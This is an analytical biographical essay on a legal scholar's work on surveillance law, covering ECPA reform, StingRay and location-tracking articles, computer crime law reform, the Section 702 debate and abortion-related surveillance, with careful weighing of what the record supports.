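Pell writes that she was lead counsel on ECPA reform and the PATRIOT Act reauthorization, and that she "developed hearings; drafted bills and Committee report." The congressional record supports the first claim better than the second.

The transcripts of the first and third ECPA hearings list only two majority staff members present, Pell and David Lachmann, the subcommittee's chief of staff. Only Pell had the title of counsel, as one would expect if she was leading the legal work. The transcripts do not show who chose the witnesses or wrote the members' questions.

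Her CV is the only evidence of her role in H.R. 3845. The transcripts of the two days of debate don't list her among the staff, but this proves little, since they name only a few senior staff and the clerk. The committee's report carries Conyers's name, as is normal, and does not credit the staff who wrote it. She had recently worked on terrorism trials and in the Justice Department's leadership offices, so it is entirely plausible that she drafted much of the bill and the report. But she cannot have originated all of the bill, because Nadler told the committee that he had been introducing legislation on national security letters for four years, and thanked Conyers for including it.

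### The location proposal of 2012

After leaving government, Pell returned to the subject of the second ECPA hearing, police access to phone location, in an article with the computer scientist Christopher Soghoian. In *Can You See Me Now?*, Pell and Soghoian (2012) proposed a law with clear rules for judges, police and phone companies. They wanted a balance that would leave all of them better off than existing law did, without necessarily giving each side what it wanted. That aim fits the article's subtitle, which describes the standards as ones "that Congress could enact."

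The courts had made such a law more urgent. Dempsey had counted at least 30 published federal opinions on phone location in five years, with varying conclusions. In January 2012 the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Jones*, about a GPS tracker that police had attached to a car. As Lawfare explained in its notice of the article, the majority required a warrant because the police had physically intruded on the car. Phone tracking involves no such intrusion, so the ruling left open whether it requires a warrant.

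Suppose detectives investigating a series of robberies ask a phone company for a suspect's movements over the past month and live tracking of the phone for the next week. In 2012, one judge might have accepted specific facts showing that the data would help the investigation, while another judge in the same district might have required probable cause. The past and live data might also have faced different standards. The company would have had to work out which orders it could safely obey.

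Pell and Soghoian proposed that Congress set the standard for police access to location data, so that it would not depend on which judge was on duty. They also proposed rules to protect privacy "downstream," after the police had received the data. A warrant requirement alone controls whether police get a suspect's location data, but not necessarily what they do with it after the case ends.

### Testimony on the NSA programs

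On November 4, 2013, Pell testified before the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. She lists both oral and written testimony. The hearing was about possible changes to the surveillance programs under Section 215 and FISA's Section 702, as announced in the Benton Institute's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (Nov 2013)* (2013). Dempsey, who had testified about ECPA in 2010, was now a board member.

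Pell had an unusual background for this hearing because she had worked on section 215 for a committee that discussed it in secret. In January 2014 a majority of the board recommended ending the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended it in 2015. Her testimony was one of many contributions, and there is no sign that it decided the outcome.

### The StingRay articles

A StingRay imitates a cell tower so that nearby phones connect to it, which lets the operator identify and locate them. It also collects data from bystanders' phones. By the time of the Heritage Foundation's *Geolocation Technology and Privacy*, Baltimore's police alone had used a "still largely secret technology" to locate phones 4,300 times since 2007.

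Pell and Soghoian wrote two law journal articles about these devices. The first, *A Lot More Than a Pen Register, and Less Than a Wiretap* (2013), is about oversight. Police had used StingRays for two decades without explicit permission from Congress. Because the device takes data directly from phones, no phone company can question a request or keep a record of it. Pell and Soghoian concluded that Congress needed a formal way to learn about new surveillance methods, because it cannot regulate a tool it does not know about.

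The second, *Your Secret StingRay's No Secret Anymore* (2014), is about security. A StingRay works because of weaknesses in the phone network, and anyone with the right equipment can exploit them. In the early 1990s, people could listen to cell phone calls with ordinary radio scanners. Congress banned the sale of new scanners that could do this but did not make the networks secure, and millions of old scanners stayed in use. Pell and Soghoian thought the government was repeating this mistake. Interception equipment was getting cheaper and spreading to criminals and foreign governments, while American agencies kept quiet about the weaknesses to protect their own use of them. Pell and Soghoian wanted the government to get the networks fixed, even if that made StingRays less useful to police.

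Law enforcement agencies replied that criminals who learned how the devices worked would learn to avoid them. The agencies also need to find fugitives and kidnapping victims quickly. These are good reasons to keep the details of a particular operation secret, but weaker reasons to hide the technology's existence from judges and legislators, especially once others can buy it. Fixing the networks would be a real loss for the police, but they could still get a phone's location from its carrier with a court order.

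### What the court citations show

Pell lists seven court opinions that cite the location article or the StingRay articles. Three of them give a fair idea of the range:

- In *State v. Earls* (2013), which cites the location article, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that the state constitution requires a warrant for phone location. Police had tracked a burglary suspect through his carrier without one.
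- In *State v. Andrews* (2016), which cites the first StingRay article, a Maryland appeals court required a warrant for a StingRay-type device. Baltimore police had found a man with one after getting only a pen register order, the mismatch in the article's title.
- The same man later sued the police. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, in an opinion that cites the second StingRay article, sent his case back for findings on how the device worked. It ruled for the police the following year.

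These courts could not have enacted what Pell and Soghoian proposed, because the judges were applying constitutions and the articles mostly proposed new laws for Congress to pass. The articles were probably most useful to the judges as explanations of an unfamiliar and secret technology. That is still a real influence, because a judge who thinks a StingRay is just a pen register is likely to approve it as one.

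### The law on location since then

In 2015 the Justice Department told its agents to get a warrant before using a StingRay, except in emergencies. The policy did not bind state and local police acting on their own.

The larger change came from the Supreme Court in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records with a court order that did not require probable cause. The court held, by five votes to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records. *Privacy After Carpenter*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, called the decision extraordinarily significant but urged Congress to also require a warrant for real-time tracking, which the court had not addressed. Under *Carpenter*, the robbery detectives in the earlier example would generally need a warrant for the past month's records, but the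 decision does not settle whether they need one to track the suspect over the coming week.

Reformers were still asking Congress for a full set of rules in 2026. Dempsey proposed requiring a warrant for all mobile location data in a paper for the Lawfare series that Pell edited with Richard Salgado. Salgado had testified for Google at the cloud computing hearing. Dempsey's paper also proposed a two-stage court process for searches that start from a place instead of a suspect, such as a demand for records of every phone that connected to a certain tower. It included limits on what police may do with the data afterward, a concern that Pell and Soghoian had raised in 2012.

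## Teaching, research and commentary at West Point, Brookings and Lawfare

### The Army Cyber Institute and the cyber ethics course

The Army Cyber Institute was new when Pell went to West Point in July 2014. It does academic research, advises Army leaders and describes its aim as finding solutions "where the Army is not already looking." Pell calls herself an "inaugural scholar" who helped build the institute, partly by mentoring junior scholars and Army officers.

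Pell taught constitutional and military law and designed a course on the legal, ethical and social problems of cyberspace. Its students majored in computer science, electrical engineering, English, philosophy and law. This mix suits the subject because legal and ethical questions about cyberspace, such as whether a researcher may break into a system to prove that it is insecure, are hard to answer without understanding the technology. She joined a panel on such "gray area" security research at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2018.

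Pell and Brookings both call this West Point's first cyber ethics course, which is plausible given that the institute was new. In summer 2020 she took part in a Defense Department-funded workshop on teaching ethical decision-making in cybersecurity. She received tenure that August, having published five law journal articles and two book chapters since arriving.

### When an address is also a message

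American surveillance law protects what people say more strongly than data about their communications. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to listen to a phone call. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), it held that they do not need one to collect the numbers a caller dials, because the caller voluntarily gives them to the phone company. *Smith* is a basis of the "third party doctrine," under which people can lose constitutional protection for information they give to a company.

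In *It's Too Complicated* (Bellovin et al., 2016), Pell and three computer scientists, Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze and Susan Landau, argue that neither rule works on the internet. The Harvard Journal of Law & Technology published the final version in 2017. In a short Lawfare notice of the paper, also titled *It's Too Complicated*, Landau (2017) acknowledged that many people had already called for new wiretap laws. The paper's contribution was to work through the technology in detail.

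The difficulty predates the web. Customers of the long-distance companies MCI and Sprint once had to dial a local number, then an account code, then the number they wanted. For the local phone company, only the first number was an address, and the other digits were content that it carried to another company.

A web search is a more familiar example. Someone searches Google for "what is metadata" and clicks on a result that seems to lead to Wikipedia. The link actually leads to a long Google address that contains the Wikipedia address. Google's server uses this long address to track the click, then sends the browser on to Wikipedia, so the reader notices only the Wikipedia page.

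The police might then ask Google for that address. The words after the site's name reveal which article the person wanted to read, so they are content. But Google has received them, and under *Smith* that could remove their protection. Bellovin and colleagues argue that people can hardly volunteer information to Google when they do not know Google is getting it. They call voluntary disclosure online a "legal fiction" and advise prosecutors to get a warrant.

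Even a website's name can be both address and content. If several sites share a server, the name first directs the request to the right machine and then identifies which site to open. The hosting service's decisions determine whether an outside company reads the name at that second step. The user cannot know about those decisions, and even the site's owner may not.

These examples are more damaging to the third party doctrine than to the distinction between content and other data. Bellovin and colleagues write that the distinction has eroded "to the point of collapse," but they also say that the part of a web address after the site's name is always content. A judge could therefore keep the distinction where it is clear and give up the idea that users volunteer everything a company receives. The Supreme Court moved in that direction in *Carpenter*, its 2018 decision on phone location records.

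The four authors advised judges to ask what a pen register would collect and whether the technology could limit collection to addressing data, but they did not draft a new statute. The Justice Department was already wary enough to tell prosecutors to consult headquarters before using a pen register order to collect web addresses.

### When to disclose a software flaw

The Stanford Center for Internet and Society describes Pell as interested in the tension between helping law enforcement and making networks more secure. Her StingRay articles were about one example, and software flaws are another. An agency that discovers a flaw can either tell the software's maker, who can repair it, or keep it secret and use it to break into a target's computer. The U.S. government decides which to do through the Vulnerability Equities Process.

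In 2017 Pell and Lieutenant Colonel James Finocchiaro published a paper about this in the Connecticut Law Review, *The Ethical Imperative for a Vulnerability Equities Process*. They argued that such a process is ethically necessary and proposed using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to aid it. Security teams use the system to rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a computer remotely, for example, would score near the top.

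A high score could show officials that keeping the flaw secret would leave the public badly exposed. But it would not measure how useful the flaw is for intelligence or how soon a rival might find it, so it could be only one part of the decision. *Developing an Objective, Repeatable Scoring System for a Vulnerability Equities Process* (Romanosky, 2019) proposed a score designed for the process itself.

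Experts disagreed about whether the process should exist. In October 2016 Pell moderated a panel on the process, which The CyberWire covered in *The Vulnerability Equities Process*. She opened with the Playpen case, in which the FBI had exploited a flaw to identify visitors to a child sexual abuse site. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had asked a court to order the FBI to disclose the flaw so it could protect its users.

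Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, defended the process and its presumption in favor of disclosure. Dave Aitel, who ran the security company Immunity, called it "a PR sham" that gave away expensive tools and should be abolished. Bellovin considered it imperfect but useful.

Pell asked whether the government needed research into what its adversaries were discovering. Much of the dispute depends on how often rivals find the same flaws. If they rarely do, keeping a flaw secret does the public little harm, but if they often do, the government is leaving Americans open to attacks that it could have prevented. Aitel thought such rediscovery was relatively rare, and Schwartz retorted that Aitel had "no idea" what research existed. Pell's question does not show her own view. The title of her paper the following year is better evidence of it, and that title is incompatible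 with Aitel's view.

### A replacement for the computer crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main federal law against hacking. It punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have, but Congress never defined authorization. In *Broken* (2019), Pell and Andrea Matwyshyn, a law professor who also works on computer security, concluded that the law's core provisions were beyond repair and drafted new ones.

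Their clearest example of the problem is *United States v. Drew*. Lori Drew, an adult, created a Myspace profile for a fictional 16-year-old boy. The "boy" flirted with a 13-year-old girl and then rejected her, and she killed herself. Prosecutors argued that the false profile broke Myspace's terms of service and so made Drew's access a crime. Under that theory, anyone who broke a website's terms might be a criminal. A jury convicted Drew of two misdemeanors, but the judge threw out the verdict.

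Matwyshyn and Pell also objected that judges use rulings from private lawsuits as precedents in criminal cases, so a weak claim by one company against another can widen a criminal law. They thought the act provided too little authority and too little oversight for joint operations by the government and companies to stop malware from spreading.

Their Computer Intrusion and Abuse Act would drop the idea of authorized access. A court would instead ask whether there was technical harm, what the accused intended, and whether the computer's owner consented. Technical harm means damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Using a false name on a website causes no such damage, so Drew's profile would presumably not have been a computer crime. The draft also included a defense for security researchers and a separate offense for epidemic malware.

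It would have ended private lawsuits under the act. That would have stopped judges from mixing civil and criminal precedents, but it would also have left companies more dependent on prosecutors, who cannot take every case.

The Supreme Court narrowed the existing law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Lower courts had disagreed about the issue for more than a decade, according to Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*. The Court ruled for a police sergeant who had searched a license plate database in return for money, because his job allowed him to use the database. Matwyshyn and Pell had proposed a specific offense for government employees who abuse a position of trust, which might have covered him.

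McCarthy (2026) reported in *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA 'Loss' Beyond Technological Harm* that courts still disagreed about the role of technological harm five years after *Van Buren*. Congress has not adopted the replacement that Matwyshyn and Pell drafted.

### What she did at Lawfare

Pell's CV lists six Lawfare articles between June 2022 and September 2023, two of them with co-authors. She wrote about surveillance, the Trump prosecution, private companies defending networks in wartime, and the Biden administration's cybersecurity strategy. She also interviewed podcast guests, including James Dempsey and John Carlin on cybersecurity law, and answered subscribers' questions. Her largest known editing project, the series on ECPA with Richard Salgado, probably came after she stopped being a senior editor.

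The title therefore seems to have involved at least as much writing and interviewing as editing, though editing is usually unsigned and she may have done a good deal of it. Her own articles are much better evidence of her opinions than her podcast questions.

### The fight over Section 702

Section 702 of FISA lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including those with Americans, from American companies without a warrant for each target. The FBI can search the collected messages for an American's name or email address without court approval. The law was due to expire on December 31, 2023, and the Biden administration opposed requiring a court order before such searches.

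Pell (2023), in *A Pound of Flash*, warned the administration that it might lose Section 702 entirely by refusing to compromise. She considered the law a valuable power that had saved lives. She recalled that in 2009 House Republicans had been friendlier than Democrats to the Obama Justice Department's surveillance requests. By 2023, however, many Republicans distrusted the FBI, and Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of her old committee, agreed with Jerrold Nadler that the law needed significant reform.

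Pell also described, from experience, how an administration can stop a bill it dislikes by pointing out every defect in the draft without helping to fix any. She wanted the Biden administration to help Congress write a workable rule, with exceptions for emergencies and money to carry it out.

Pell's case for a court order started with the FBI's improper searches for people connected to the George Floyd protests and the January 6 attack, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional candidate. A presidential advisory board found deliberate misconduct "exceedingly rare," and most of the violations happened because agents misunderstood the rules. Pell thought requiring a court order for every search would at least give them a simpler rule to follow.

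The FBI's history gives some reason to doubt this. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, told Congress in January that from 2018 to 2024 the law had required a warrant in a subset of criminal investigations, and that the FBI never complied. A general rule might be harder to overlook than that narrow one, but it would still need to be enforced.

Pell acknowledged that the rule would also be difficult to write. In criminal cases, the government must show probable cause that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. In ordinary FISA cases, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Neither test fits well when the FBI is searching for information about a possible victim, such as an American executive whom foreign hackers may be planning to attack. Pell suggested that Congress could use a lower standard for some searches and accept that the government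 would sometimes fail to meet it.

The strongest objection is the volume of applications. According to a critique of the reform bills published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, there were more than 127,000 searches using Americans' details in 2022. The surveillance court issued 337 probable cause orders under traditional FISA that year, and its 11 judges could not handle hundreds of times as many applications, whatever the legal standard. A narrower rule might be manageable. The majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board wanted to require a court order only to see the results of a search, so a search that found nothing would not need one.

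The administration's gamble worked in the short run. In April 2024 Congress renewed Section 702 for two years, after a House amendment to require warrants failed on a 212–212 tie. The new law put some limits on FBI searches, as Pell had expected. Goitein acknowledged that violations seemed to have fallen since then, though the Justice Department's inspector general thought it too early to say the problem was over. Gerstell (2026) argued in *FISA Section 702 Isn't Broken* that the improvement was a reason to renew the law without further changes.

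Congress could not agree when the two years were up. It passed a short extension in April 2026, and Section 702 expired on June 12, according to EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). In *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*, Tuccille (2026) quoted Markwayne Mullin, the secretary of homeland security, as saying that other ways to do the work existed but were "significantly more difficult." Earlier versions of the law let surveillance already approved by the court run until the approval ended, so some collection may have continued after June.

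Seven Republican senators joined most Democrats in blocking a renewal bill. They wanted meaningful reforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Stop the FISA Fearmongering and Allow Fair Votes on Reforms*. But Mark Warner, a Democrat who had helped draft the bill, voted against it because he had doubts about Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence. In late October, Brown (2026) wrote in *Civil rights era surveillance threatened dissent. AI is a bigger threat* that the vote had stalled and that Congress was expected to take it up after the November elections.

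Pell's warning came true almost three years later, but only partly for the reasons she gave. The alliance between Democrats and Republicans who distrusted the FBI contributed, but so did a quarrel over who should run the intelligence agencies.

### The Trump documents case

In June 2023, special counsel Jack Smith charged Donald Trump in the Southern District of Florida over classified documents kept at Mar-a-Lago. Some commentators thought he should have chosen a district whose judges knew more about classified evidence. In *Don't Write Off the Southern District of Florida in the Trump Prosecution*, Pell (2023) replied that defendants have a constitutional right to be tried where the alleged crime took place. Bringing the case in Florida removed a possible ground for appeal.

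She added that judges in the district had dealt with classified evidence in the cases of the Panamanian dictator Manuel Noriega, a Cuban spy ring and José Padilla. Pell disclosed that she had handled most of the classified evidence litigation in the Padilla case, a clearer account of her role than the official announcements gave. She also praised Padilla's lawyer, Michael Caruso, writing that after his closing argument she "thought we might lose the case."

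Pell recognized that the judge, Aileen Cannon, was a problem. Cannon had no experience with classified evidence, and her earlier rulings on the Mar-a-Lago search had forced the government to appeal twice. Pell suggested that Cannon could consult her colleagues and that Smith should bring in the appeals specialists at the Miami prosecutors' office, where Pell had spent her first six months.

Washington Monthly's *Jack Smith's Original Sin* (2024) called Smith's choice of Florida "a strategic, if not catastrophic, error." By then Cannon had canceled the May 2024 trial date and refused to set another. In July she dismissed the case, ruling that Smith's appointment was unlawful. Smith dropped the appeal against Trump after Trump won the election.

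Pell was right that the district had experience with such cases, but this did not help the prosecution once the case went to a judge who lacked it. Her point about location still holds despite the result, because a conviction in Washington might have been overturned for being tried in the wrong place.

### Abortion prosecutions after Dobbs

In her first years at Brookings, Pell mainly researched the use of surveillance in abortion cases, working with Jolynn Dellinger, a privacy scholar at Duke. Their first article, *The Impotence of the Fourth Amendment in a Post-Roe World*, came out on Lawfare on June 13, 2022, eleven days before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. In August they published *Privacy In Peril: From Reproductive Freedom to Forced Birth* on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law.

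The first article's title points to a weakness in American privacy law. The Fourth Amendment limits how police search but not what a state may make a crime. Where abortion is illegal, police with probable cause can get a warrant for a woman's messages or her phone's location, just as they could in a burglary case. The warrant requirements Pell had supported for a decade would therefore do little to protect the woman.

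Pell spoke about the subject at a Duke Law School symposium and on an American Bar Association panel in February 2023. *Bodies of Evidence*, a longer article with Dellinger on abortion prosecutions and the surveillance of women after *Dobbs*, was due to appear in a Duke law journal in April 2024.

### Artificial intelligence

There is very little on record about Pell's views on artificial intelligence. None of the publications, talks or interviews in her CV has AI in its title, and her Brookings biography does not list it among her research subjects. The closest item is a 2016 talk at West Point, *The Grand Cyber Challenge and the IoT*, presumably about a Pentagon contest for machines that find and repair software flaws on their own. The latest item in the CV is an article due out in April 2024, so it would not show any later writing or remarks on AI.

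Matwyshyn (2026), Pell's former co-author, thanks Pell in an article on AI business models as someone with whom she "incubated" ideas for an earlier version, which had a different title. Matwyshyn does not specify which ideas, or whether Pell agrees with the finished article.
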